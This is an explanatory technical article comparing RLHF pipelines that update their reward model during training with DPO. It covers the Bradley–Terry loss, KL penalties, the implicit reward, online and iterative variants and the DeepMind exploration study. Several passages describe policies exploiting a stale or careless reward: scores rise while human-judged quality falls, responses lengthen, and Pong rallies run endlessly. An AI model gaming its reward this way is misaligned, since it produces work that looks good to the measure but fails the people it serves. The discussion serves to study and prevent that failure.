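# Updating the reward function live from human feedback, compared with direct preference optimisation

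## What does it mean to update a reward function while a model trains on it?

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its actions and making the high-scoring ones more likely. The reward function is the rule that produces the scores. The model being trained is called the policy, and it gives each possible action a probability. For a chatbot, an action is a whole response to a prompt. Traditionally, a designer writes the reward function before training starts. That works for a board game with a clear winner. It works much less well for a household robot or a car in city traffic, two examples from *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023). Success in these tasks is hard to define, and a policy can score well on a careless rule without doing the job.

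Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) replaces the hand-written rule with a learned one. People compare samples of the model's behaviour, and a neural network called the reward model learns to predict their choices. The policy then trains to produce behaviour that the reward model scores highly. In the simplest version, developers fit the reward model once and keep it fixed. Live reward updating means revising the reward function with new feedback while the policy is still training on it.

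*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, a method that trains the policy on human comparisons with a classification loss. DPO has no separate reward model to freeze or update.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

Both approaches learn from preference pairs, each made up of two responses to one prompt and a label for the one a person preferred. The usual reason for collecting comparisons is that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, as Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The label is only relative, because the labeller picks the better answer even when both are wrong.

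People also disagree. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, the labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. So the reward model predicts a probability of preference, and the standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, makes that probability depend only on the gap between two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

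Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two responses. If the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1, the gap is 1, and the formula predicts that people choose A 73% of the time. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same 73% as 2 and 1, so the absolute level of a reward has no meaning by itself.

Fitting the reward model means adjusting the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss for each pair is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labeller's choice. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the labeller chose A and 1.31 if the labeller chose B. A label for B therefore pulls the two scores towards each other, and enough such labels reverse their order.

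### The pipeline with a frozen reward model

OpenAI trained InstructGPT to follow a broad range of instructions, using a three-step method that earlier researchers had applied to narrower tasks such as summarising text. First, labellers from a team of about 40 contractors wrote demonstrations of good answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. Next, labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each of some 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 preference pairs, and OpenAI trained a reward model with 6 billion parameters on these pairs. Last, with no further human labelling, the policy answered another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusted the policy towards higher scores. OpenAI noted that developers can repeat the last two steps with comparisons of the newer policy's responses.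 It did a little of this, but most of its comparisons used responses from the supervised models.

The policy does not maximise the bare score. Rafailov and colleagues give the usual objective, which in words is:

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference model)

The reference model is normally the supervised model from the first step. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving. For a single response, the penalty is β times the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's. With β at 0.1, a response that the policy has made 20 times more likely than the reference model did loses 0.3 points, and one that it has made 1,000 times more likely loses 0.7. This KL penalty keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward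 model is accurate, and it preserves some variety in the output. It does not correct the reward model's scores, so if the reward model overrates an odd response by a full point, the extra reward exceeds either of these penalties.

### Why a frozen reward model goes stale

The reward model learned from responses that the supervised model wrote. As training changes the policy, its responses change too, so the reward model has to extrapolate to score them. The typical symptom is that the reward keeps rising while quality as judged by people stalls or falls.

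*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) makes the argument exact. On the current policy's responses, the reward model that best fits human choices between the starting policy's responses can never do better than the one that best fits choices between the current responses, and after the first training step it generally does worse. Even unlimited comparisons from the starting policy would not fix this, because the fit would still converge to the model that is best for the starting policy's responses. The argument assumes that no setting of the network's parameters reproduces human judgement exactly, which seems safe. Similarly, when a straight line is fitted to one stretch of a curve, adding more points from that stretch never makes the line right elsewhere.

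*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained 15 successive versions of the model behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The September 2024 reward model predicted the annotators' choice in 72.5% of that month's comparisons, but in only 56–58% of those from October, November and December, where chance would give 50%. The December reward model, trained on all the data up to then, reached 74.2% on the December batch and between 73.5% and 75.4% on the three older ones. As the policy changed over those months, Meta also revised the questions it put to annotators and drew its conversations from fresh user traffic, so policy drift explains an unknown share of the fall.

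A drop in a reward model's accuracy does not always mean that the model is stale. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), an early report from Anthropic, describes a final reward model trained on data from every stage of the project. It was right on 74% of comparisons between responses from the early models but only 67% of those from the latest policies. Good responses are harder to tell apart, and new data cannot remove all of that difficulty. Refreshing the data still helped in a controlled experiment. The team trained two policies with identical settings, one on about 44,000 comparisons of early models' responses and the other on an equally large mixture that included responses from newer policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

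In one experiment in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026), the researchers fitted a reward on eight features of the text and froze it. The average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens (word fragments) during training, because length had separated good samples from bad ones at the start and the frozen reward kept rewarding it. The model trained with a reward refitted as the policy changed scored 85.8% against a standard instruction-tuned model, compared with 58.1% under the frozen reward. That reward came from human demonstrations instead of preference pairs, so the numbers do not transfer directly to RLHF.

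### How often the reward changes

The obvious remedy for a fixed reward that goes stale is to refit it, and pipelines differ mainly in how often they do so. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) distinguishes a clock that counts the policy's actions from one that counts revisions of the reward rule. A frozen pipeline never revises the rule, while a pipeline at the other extreme revises it every time the policy acts.

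In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind compared several of these schedules, using a large reward model to simulate the human judges. Their offline schedule gathers every comparison from the starting policy, fits the reward model, and then trains the policy on that fixed reward. Their periodic schedule stops after every 400 batches of 64 comparisons (25,600 in total) to refit the reward model on everything collected so far, which produces about eight reward models over 200,000 comparisons.

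Commercial pipelines often follow this kind of periodic schedule. Lambert reports that data vendors deliver preference pairs in weekly batches, under contracts that might run for six weeks. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a weekly cycle in which developers give crowdworkers the newest policy and collect new comparisons. Four of Meta's reward models are dated between 25 and 41 days apart.

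Strictly speaking, some periodic pipelines are a series of pipelines with frozen reward models. In the periodic schedule of Asghari and colleagues, both the reward model and the policy restart from their initial parameters in every round, so the reward stays fixed within each training run. Their online schedule instead makes a small adjustment to the existing reward model, then to the existing policy, after each batch of 64 prompts. Over 200,000 choices, the reward changes more than 3,000 times while the policy trains on it.

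Systems that learn while a person watches are even faster. In TAMER, a 2009 method for training agents with live approval and disapproval, the agent builds a model of the person's feedback as it arrives and picks the actions that should earn the most approval.

The main reason not to refit the reward model constantly is the computation required. Ackermann and colleagues note that the correct treatment would retrain it after every policy update, but they call this computationally infeasible and retrain at intervals instead. Making small adjustments, as in the DeepMind schedule, is one way to avoid so much computation.

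The names in the literature do not follow this scale, so readers have to check how often the reward changes in each case. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) treats "iterated RLHF" and "online RLHF" as the same thing, and *RLHF Workflow* (2024) combines them as "online iterative RLHF". Anthropic's 2022 report calls its procedure "iterated online RLHF" but acknowledges that this is an unusual use of "online", since the team trained a new model in each round. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) reserves "iterative" for large batches with few policy updates, as distinct from learning after every preference pair. The textbook *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses "online RLHF" for a loop that adds one new comparison per iteration and refits on the growing dataset. Researchers working on robots and games use "interactive"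 or "preference-based" reinforcement learning, terms whose boundaries Kaufmann and colleagues describe as overlapping and sometimes conflicting.

### Live feedback, live reward, live policy

Some of the confusion arises because three separate things can be live: the human judgements, the reward function and the policy whose responses go into training. Ordinary RLHF with a frozen reward model already has a live policy. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) classes it as on-policy learning because each update uses fresh responses from the current model. The label doesn't indicate whether the reward function is also being updated. "On-policy" is used more loosely for preference data, where Lambert notes that it can mean data from the same family of models, not necessarily from the latest version.

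A reward can also change without new human judgements. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, present a method called R2M that updates a small part of the reward model at every training step. It feeds the policy's internal activations into the reward model and builds preference pairs from the responses that the reward model scored highest and lowest. Ackermann and colleagues keep their old comparisons and give more weight to the ones that the current policy would be likely to produce. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) adapts a reward model to the current policy's responses throughout PPO training. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) describes the whole field as moving towards reward and policy that evolve together. All of these methods address drift, but none of them collects human judgements of the new responses, so a reward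 model that misjudges those responses may still misjudge them after it is updated.

Feedback can also arrive continuously while the reward model is updated only at intervals. Users react to Meta's chat characters all day, but Meta waits until the next refit to train the reward model on a curated and annotated selection of those reactions.

| Pipeline | New human judgements during training | Reward changes | Responses come from the current policy |
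|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF with a frozen reward model | No | No | Yes |
| Periodic RLHF | Between rounds | Between rounds | Yes |
| Online RLHF in Asghari and colleagues | Every 64 prompts (simulated judges) | Every 64 prompts | Yes |
| R2M in Huang and colleagues | No | Every training step | Yes |
| DPO on a fixed dataset | No | No separate reward model | No |

### Shaping and replacement

Changing a reward during training is often called dynamic reward shaping, but that name is usually wrong for language models. Suppose a robot earns one point for putting a cup on a shelf. A trainer who adds small bonuses for moving towards the shelf is shaping the reward, because the original point stays in place and the finished robot is still judged by it. If the trainer instead removes that point and takes the whole score from a model of human approval, they have replaced the reward.

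Bahrpeyma bases a classification on this difference. Shaping keeps the task reward R and adds a changing term F, so the learner receives R + F. Replacement uses a learned or generated reward instead of R. A third class redistributes or relabels the existing reward. A fourth, which Bahrpeyma calls reward-adjacent guidance, leaves the reward unchanged and steers the learner by other means. These definitions were proposed for that review and are not established terms, but they sort the methods discussed here cleanly. RLHF with a retrained reward model and TAMER are both examples of replacement.

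The distinction matters because adding a potential-based shaping term to a reward provably leaves the best policy unchanged, but that guarantee applies directly only where there is a task reward to preserve. A chatbot trained by RLHF has no such reward. Without the reward model, there is no formula for a good response, only people's judgement and whatever outside tests the developers run. The KL penalty is an added term, but it doesn't change this because the score it adjusts is itself learned. If a system trained on mathematics problems with checkable answers and received a bonus from a human-preference model, the bonus would count as shaping, since the answer check would still apply.

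DPO belongs with reward-adjacent guidance, and Bahrpeyma includes it in the classification only as a boundary case. DPO raises and lowers the probabilities of responses directly from the labels, without giving the learner a reward.

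## How does direct preference optimisation learn without a separate reward model?

DPO starts from the same KL-penalised objective as RLHF. For any given reward function, that objective has exactly one best policy, and a formula defines this policy in terms of the reward. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula to express the reward in terms of the policy, which lets developers fit the policy to human choices in the way they would otherwise fit a reward model.

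### From a reward to a policy and back

Write π(y|x) for the probability that the policy gives response y to prompt x, and π_ref(y|x) for the same probability under the reference model. The RLHF objective is then the average, over the policy's own responses, of

r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

Lambert, in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, works through the solution line by line. Dividing by −β turns the task into minimising the average of log(π/π_ref) − r/β. Apart from a constant for each prompt, that average is the KL divergence between the policy and one particular distribution:

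π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

A KL divergence is never negative, and it equals zero only when the two distributions match, so π* is the best policy. The formula multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β), then divides by Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to 1. If β is 0.1 and one response's reward is 0.3 higher than another's, the ratio of the first response's probability to the second's is about 20 times what it was under the reference policy.

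Nobody can use this formula directly on a language model, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response to the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues instead took logarithms and solved for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is still there, but it depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the gap between two rewards for the same prompt, so the two Z terms cancel:

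P(A preferred to B) = σ(β log(π*(A|x)/π_ref(A|x)) − β log(π*(B|x)/π_ref(B|x)))

Here σ(z) is the logistic function, 1/(1 + exp(−z)). The right-hand side contains only probabilities from two language models. Developers can therefore put the policy they are training in place of π* and adjust it until the recorded choices become as probable as possible. For one preference pair, the loss is

−log σ(β × (log-ratio of chosen response − log-ratio of rejected response))

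where a response's log-ratio is log(π/π_ref). This is the loss for fitting a reward model, with β times the log-ratio in place of the score.

### One pair, worked through

At the start of training, the policy is usually a copy of the reference model, so both log-ratios are 0, the predicted preference is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. Suppose β is 0.1 and, after some training, the chosen response has a log-ratio of +2 and the rejected response has a log-ratio of −1. The policy now gives the chosen response about 7.4 times its reference probability and the rejected response about 0.37 times its reference probability. The log-ratios differ by 3, and multiplying by β gives a margin of 0.3. The predicted preference is then 0.574 and the loss is 0.554.

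The next update pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected one down, with a weight of 1 − 0.574 = 0.426. If the policy ranked the rejected response higher by the same margin, the weight would be 0.574. At a margin of 3 in favour of the chosen response, it would be only 0.047, so pairs that the policy already fits well have little influence. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

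The loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios. Log-ratios of −1 and −4 give the same margin as +2 and −1, although in the first case both responses have become less likely. Lambert describes it as a core issue with DPO that training often lowers both probabilities, and lowers the rejected one further. The remaining probability goes to responses outside the pair, and the loss does not control which ones. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) show in *The Importance of Online Data* that this can be useful. If responses share features, the probability can move to a better response that no labeller saw. Without shared features, DPO can raise the probability of a poor response instead.

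A policy can also have a positive margin and still favour the rejected response. If the reference model made the rejected response 1,000 times more likely than the chosen one, a log-ratio difference of 3 only reduces that to about 50 times. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue from such cases that the two methods have the same objective only when the reference model is good enough. However, the algebra above does not need that condition. With a true reward gap of 0.3, the best RLHF policy would also leave the rejected response about 50 times more likely, because of the KL penalty that both methods share.

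### The implicit reward

Researchers call β log(π/π_ref) the implicit reward. In the worked pair, it is 0.2 for the chosen response and −0.1 for the rejected one. Anyone with both models can compute it for any response, including those outside the training data. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) describes how developers can split the implicit reward into rewards for individual tokens and use those in reinforcement learning.

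Rafailov and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that every reward function has an equivalent of this form, so the restriction loses no generality in principle. The two differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt, which changes neither the predicted choices nor the best policy. A lemma in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) shows that, conversely, a policy is the KL-penalised optimum of its own implicit reward. In DPO, one set of probabilities defines both the policy and its reward, so they change together, whereas in RLHF the policy needs many training steps to adjust to a change in the reward model.

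The implicit reward starts at zero for every response and changes with every update. *Se-DPO* (2026) measured its size for each token during a DPO run. The ranking of tokens by this size moved closer to the final ranking as training went on, but the top fifth had only limited overlap with the final top fifth, so the reward was still shifting between tokens well into the run.

Changes in the implicit reward during ordinary DPO differ from live reward updating because DPO trains on a fixed set of stored labels. The implicit reward changes for the same reason that a reward model's scores change while developers fit it. If the policy drifts into a style that no labeller has judged, there are no new labels to correct the implicit reward there.

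### When DPO and RLHF reach the same policy

Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, prove that both methods reach the best policy under ideal conditions. These conditions are that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, comparisons are unlimited, and training finds the exact minimum of each loss. The reward model must also be able to represent the true reward, and the policy the true optimum. Song and colleagues call the general claim of equivalence "folklore", since it requires the implicit reward to be right for every prompt and every response. Supervised training can at best make the implicit reward accurate on average over responses like those in the data.

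One condition that fails in practice is coverage of the possible responses. In a simplified version of Song and colleagues' counterexample, the reference model produces responses A and B with probability 0.5 each and never produces C. People like A and B equally, so the best policy is the reference model itself. But a policy that gives A and B probabilities of 0.45 each and C 0.10 has the same DPO loss, because A and B still have equal log-ratios. So does a policy that produces C 90% of the time and splits the rest equally between A and B. RLHF measures the KL penalty on the policy's own responses, so the penalty would be infinite for any policy that could produce C.

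A real language model gives almost every string some tiny probability, so the penalty would be large instead of infinite, but the difference between the methods remains. Song and colleagues prove that DPO's guarantee needs a reference model that covers every response any candidate policy might produce, while RLHF needs this only for policies within a certain KL distance of the reference model. Their result for RLHF assumes that the reward model's scores are bounded, since an unlimited score for C would break RLHF too. They also tested a hybrid method that adds a KL penalty, measured on fresh unlabelled responses, to the DPO loss. In a summarisation model with 2.8 billion parameters, the hybrid reduced the final KL divergence from 69 to 49.

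DPO's result also depends on what the policy network can express. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that DPO finds the closest match to the true reward among the implicit rewards that the policy can express. The closest match depends on how often each pair of responses appears in the data. In their example, three responses have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the policy has a single adjustable parameter. Raising it makes the first response more likely and the second, which is the best, less likely. If most comparisons are between the first response and the third, people mostly choose the first, so DPO raises the parameter and the average reward falls below its starting value. This happens even with unlimited, perfectly clean comparisons. A separate reward model would learn all three rewards correctly, and training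 the policy on them would lower the parameter.

A language model has billions of parameters, so the example proves only that such a failure is possible. It doesn't show that a separate reward model is always safer. Shi and colleagues show that with unlimited data, RLHF does at least as well as DPO when only the policy is too limited, while DPO does at least as well as RLHF when only the reward model is too limited. The second case is realistic, because InstructGPT's reward model was far smaller than the largest policy trained with it, which had 175 billion parameters.

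With limited data, the methods can differ in accuracy even if both networks are adequate. Shi and colleagues construct a task where the reward could depend on d features but only k of them matter. With n comparisons, DPO's error is at least on the order of d/n, while reward learning can achieve an error of roughly k log(d)/n. If 10 of 1,000 features matter, the first figure is about 14 times the second, ignoring constants. Achieving the lower error requires a fitting method that favours rewards with few features, which the standard reward-model loss does not do.

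### How well the implicit reward judges new responses

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained both kinds of reward from the same language models, with the same preference data and the same loss. The separate reward model computed its score from the network's internal representation of the whole response. The implicit reward used the log-ratio. The researchers then measured how often each ranked a new pair correctly, averaging over six models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters:

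| Test responses | Separate reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training (general chat) | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

Razin and colleagues attribute the gap to how each reward handles wording. A separate reward model can apply a judgement to new wording because texts with similar meanings tend to have similar internal representations. The implicit reward adds up the log-ratios of particular tokens. Training that makes "Yes" a likelier opening can therefore make "Absolutely" less likely, even though the two answers mean the same. In a controlled test, the researchers trained models to prefer four statements of agreement over four of disagreement. Both kinds of reward ranked the original statements perfectly. On paraphrases, the separate reward models were still always right, but the implicit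 rewards were right only 2% of the time.

An implicit reward can recognise good answers even when the model cannot write them. Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. The implicit reward identified the correct route in 99.3% of test pairs, although the model could not produce a single correct route. This counts against one rival explanation, that an implicit reward has a harder task because the same network must write good answers as well as recognise them.

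The implicit reward's advantage on mathematics and code is less certain. Both kinds of reward were close to chance, at 50.5% and 51.7%, when trained on mathematics and tested on chat and code. These accuracies measure how well the rewards rank given responses, not how well a DPO-trained policy writes. They matter most when developers reuse the implicit reward to score new text.

### Iterative and online DPO

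The preference pairs often come from other models. Lambert notes that the developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 took the chosen responses from a Qwen 3 model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected responses from a Qwen 3 model with 0.6 billion. The derivation does not require the pairs to be collected before training, and online DPO collects them from the current policy during training.

In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) repeatedly drew a prompt, sampled two responses from the current policy, had a labeller choose between them, and applied one update with the DPO loss. The update treats the two responses as fixed data, so the calculation is the same as in ordinary DPO. The labeller was a large language model, PaLM 2-L, because continuous human labelling would have been too expensive. It chose between responses from the much smaller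 PaLM 2-XS, judging each pair in both orders to cancel any preference for the first or second position.

This arrangement lets developers change the goal by editing the labeller's instructions. When Guo and colleagues asked for shorter answers, the average response fell from about 120 tokens to about 40. Human raters also preferred the online version to DPO trained on a fixed dataset in all three tasks the researchers tried.

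Iterative DPO works in larger rounds. *RLHF Workflow* runs three rounds, each with 20,000 new prompts. The current policy writes several responses to each prompt, and a reward model picks the best and the worst to form a preference pair. DPO then trains the policy on all the pairs collected so far. The original supervised model remains the reference throughout, so the KL penalty always measures how far the policy has moved from that model.

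The reward model in this procedure is fitted on public preference datasets and then frozen, so it can become outdated, as in RLHF. Guo and colleagues point out this weakness in methods that label with a reward model. Their labeller did not learn from an earlier policy's responses, but its judgement is also fixed unless someone rewrites the instructions. Human labellers would provide new evidence in every round, so the implicit reward would be updated live in the full sense.

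| Method | Responses in the training pairs | Labeller | Separate reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on a fixed dataset | Collected beforehand | People or a model, beforehand | None |
| Iterative DPO in *RLHF Workflow* | Current policy, in rounds | Frozen reward model | Yes |
| Online DPO in Guo and colleagues | Current policy, at every step | Prompted language model | None |
| Online DPO with human labels | Current policy | People, during training | None |

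DPO still differs from RLHF when it trains on fresh responses. Shi and colleagues show that, with a suitable sampling scheme, the online DPO loss approximates the true KL-penalised objective if the implicit reward is already close to the true one. But if the policy network cannot represent the best policy, online DPO can perform worse than RLHF even with that scheme.

Online DPO also needs a label for every new pair. A reward model trained on existing human judgements can score any number of new responses, as InstructGPT's did. To label as many responses for online DPO without collecting more human judgements, developers have to use another model, which then judges responses much as a reward model would.

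## How does a pipeline update its reward model as human choices arrive?

Pipelines that keep updating a separate reward model differ in how quickly a new human choice affects the policy and in how they pick which samples people compare.

### Three processes running side by side

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained Atari players and simulated robots with three processes that ran at the same time. The first ran the policy in the game or simulator and used a standard reinforcement learning algorithm to train it to maximise predicted reward. The second sent pairs of one- to two-second clips of the policy's behaviour to a person, who chose the better clip, called a tie or marked the two as impossible to compare. The third fitted the reward model to the choices collected so far. None waited for the others to finish, so the reward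 could change while the policy was training on it.

The reward model scored each moment of a clip, and the Bradley–Terry formula converted the total scores of two clips into the probability that a person would prefer one over the other. To allow for careless answers, the researchers assumed that people respond at random 10% of the time, so the predicted probability of any choice never exceeded 95%, however far apart the totals were.

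People compared clips more often early in training. On the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons used clips from an untrained policy that moved at random. On the Atari games, the first 500 of about 5,500 comparisons used such clips. The rate of comparisons then declined, and in the Atari runs it fell to half its starting level after 5 million frames and to a tenth after 45 million. This schedule gave the policy a usable reward early on and kept some comparisons for situations it would reach only later. The Atari reward model also trained on only the latest 3,000 comparisons, so that old clips would not outweigh new ones.

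People judged less than 1% of what the agents did, and each comparison took three to five seconds on average. With 700 human choices per task, the robots came close to the results of training on the true reward. On Atari games, some agents matched or beat ordinary reinforcement learning, but the one playing Q*bert never got past the first level with human feedback. The researchers also used 900 choices, collected in under an hour, to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task with no ready-made reward function.

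In one ablation, Christiano and colleagues asked all the questions at the start of training. Performance was poor because the reward model captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and it played endless rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. An untrained player rarely wins a point, so the early clips probably contained little evidence that winning points was good.

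The choices in this experiment came from a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward, so human error can't explain the failure. But the program's labels described situations that the trained agent no longer encountered.

### Weekly rounds with crowdworkers

Comparing chatbot responses and retraining a large language model take longer than comparing short clips and retraining a small game agent. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Anthropic updated its models roughly once a week for about five weeks. Crowdworkers chatted with a 52-billion-parameter model and chose the more helpful of two responses at each turn. Anthropic added these choices to all the earlier ones, trained a new reward model and a new policy, and gave the new policy to the crowdworkers for the next round. The weekly rounds added 22,000 comparisons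 to the 96,000 helpfulness comparisons collected earlier.

Anthropic worked this way because its reward models became less reliable at high scores, where they had few examples. A policy trained to score highly writes the kind of high-scoring responses the reward models lacked. But reinforcement learning also tends to make a policy's responses more alike, which would make each week's comparisons less varied, so Anthropic deployed several snapshots of the policy at once, taken from different rounds and points in training.

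Anthropic's controlled experiment favoured the fresher data, but only about a third of the mixture came from the weekly policies. Another third came from rejection sampling, in which a model writes a batch of responses (most often 16) and a reward model picks the best. The result is good evidence for collecting comparisons of better responses but doesn't isolate the effect of the weekly updates. Anthropic also thought its crowdworkers had probably got better at the task during the project, which could have improved the later data.

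### One round of the DeepMind algorithm

Asghari and colleagues update both models after every 64 choices. Their policy is a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters that has had supervised fine-tuning but no RLHF. The reward model starts from the same network, with a new output layer (a "head") that produces a score. One round of their online version has five steps:

1. The policy writes 16 responses to each of 64 prompts.
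2. For each prompt, the algorithm selects two of the 16 responses, and a judge chooses the better one.
3. The reward model takes one training step on the 64 choices.
4. The updated reward model scores all the responses. The policy takes a step on two pairs per prompt: the pair that the judge saw, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses.
5. The policy writes 16 responses to each of another 64 prompts, which nobody judges. It takes a further step on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt, and on the second-highest and second-lowest.

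Each round therefore uses 64 judgements to train the policy on 256 pairs, drawn from 2,048 responses. For 192 of those pairs, the only preference estimate comes from the reward model. Even for the other 64, the policy trains on the reward model's estimate, not the judge's choice. If the judge picks the worse response by mistake, the reward model shifts slightly and the policy trains on the revised estimate. In online DPO, the policy would train directly on the mistaken label.

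### The policy signal and the nudge

Suppose the policy is learning from response Y, which the algorithm has paired with response Y′. The update multiplies the gradient of Y's log-probability by

p − 1/2 + ε

where p is the reward model's estimate of the probability that a judge prefers Y to Y′. A positive signal makes Y more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. The algorithm uses every pair in both orders, so Y′ gets a signal too, with 1 − p in place of p. The small constant ε is what Asghari and colleagues call an affirmative nudge.

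When p = 0.8, the signals without the nudge are +0.3 for the better response and −0.3 for the worse one. With an illustrative ε of 0.05, they become +0.35 and −0.25. The algorithm still makes the worse response less likely, but it pushes that response down less than it pushes the better one up.

Without the nudge, the policy improved for a while and then its win rate fell sharply, a pattern the researchers describe as common in earlier online methods. Two known remedies are to go back to a checkpoint saved before the fall or to lower the learning rate to delay it. Both gave worse final policies than the nudge, which prevented the fall without a lower learning rate.

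Asghari and colleagues report this effect without explaining its cause, but the arithmetic suggests one. In the example, the combined update for the pair is

0.3 × gradient of [log π(Y) − log π(Y′)] + 0.05 × gradient of [log π(Y) + log π(Y′)]

The first part only widens the gap between the two responses, so both can become less likely, as with DPO. The probability they lose goes to text that no one has compared. The second part raises the probability of both responses.

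Adding a constant to every signal normally makes no difference on average, because the upward pushes cancel out when a policy draws responses from its exact probabilities. Here they don't cancel out, because the algorithm samples each token from only the five most likely candidates. For randomly chosen responses, ε therefore raises the total probability of those five on average. So the nudge may work by keeping probability on the kind of text that the reward model scores. The published results don't test this explanation.

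The algorithm also replaces the fixed reference model in the KL penalty with a moving average of the policy's past parameters. This slows changes to the policy but sets no fixed limit on how far it can eventually move from the starting model.

### Choosing the pair to ask about

The online version picks two of the 16 responses at random. There are 120 possible pairs, and labels for many of them would give the reward model almost no information. A fourth version, called information-directed exploration, looks for the pair whose label would be most informative.

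The reward model has 100 extra heads to help find useful comparisons. The heads share the main network, so together they add well under 5% to the parameter count. Each head combines a small, fixed random network with another network that trains on the human choices. All the heads learn from the same choices, so their predictions should become similar for comparisons like those in the training data. Their predictions still differ on unfamiliar comparisons because of their random starting points.

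For each of the 120 pairs, each of the 100 heads estimates the probability that the first response would win. The algorithm sends the judge the pair whose estimates have the highest variance, which isn't necessarily the pair whose average is closest to 0.5. If all 100 heads give 0.5, they agree that the pair is a toss-up, so the variance is zero and another label would add little information. If half of them give 0.9 and half give 0.1, the average is still 0.5 but the variance is 0.16, and a label would show which half is closer to the truth.

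In one example, the task was to classify a remark about getting water from vegetables as positive or negative. The pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. The pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral.", so the reward model could learn something about the right answer from a choice between them.

The idea is older than this algorithm. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models, drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed, and showed people the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. They called the method a crude approximation, and in their ablation it did worse than random selection on some tasks. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) reported high performance with far fewer queries, using a reward model that represents its own uncertainty.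 The best rule for choosing pairs was double Thompson sampling, which draws two plausible versions of the reward at random and compares the responses that score highest under each. Only the reward model learned from the choices, while the language model stayed fixed.

### What the four versions achieved

| Version | Source of the judged responses | Choice of pair | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Starting policy | Random | Reward model first, then policy |
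| Periodic | Latest policy, replaced every 25,600 choices | Random | Both retrained from the start each time |
| Online | Current policy | Random two of 16 | Both adjusted every 64 choices |
| Information-directed | Current policy | Most disputed pair of 16 | As online, plus the 100 extra heads |

Asghari and colleagues measured each version by its win rate, the average probability that the judge prefers its response to the starting model's, over 1,000 prompts kept out of training. The three versions that collected new comparisons from updated policies did much better than the offline one, and the information-directed version did best. With fewer than 20,000 choices, it matched the win rate the offline version reached with 200,000.

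That tenfold saving is the main measured result, but it comes from several changes at once, so it overstates what live updating achieves by itself. Compared with the offline version, the best version updates the reward live, adds the nudge, trains on high- and low-scoring pairs and chooses its questions. The researchers did take care with the offline version, tuning it separately and keeping the best of its saved checkpoints.

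They also tried training the policy on new choices without a reward model. This improved somewhat on offline RLHF but was not competitive with their online version. They don't specify which methods they tried or with what settings, so this is only weak evidence against online DPO in general.

A more striking claim is that a million choices would do the work of a billion, a 1,000-fold gain. This is an extrapolation. The researchers fitted a curve to each version's win rate,

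w(n) = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

where n is the number of choices and a and b are fitted constants. The experiments stopped at 200,000 choices, so the offline curve has to hold for 5,000 times as much data as anyone collected.

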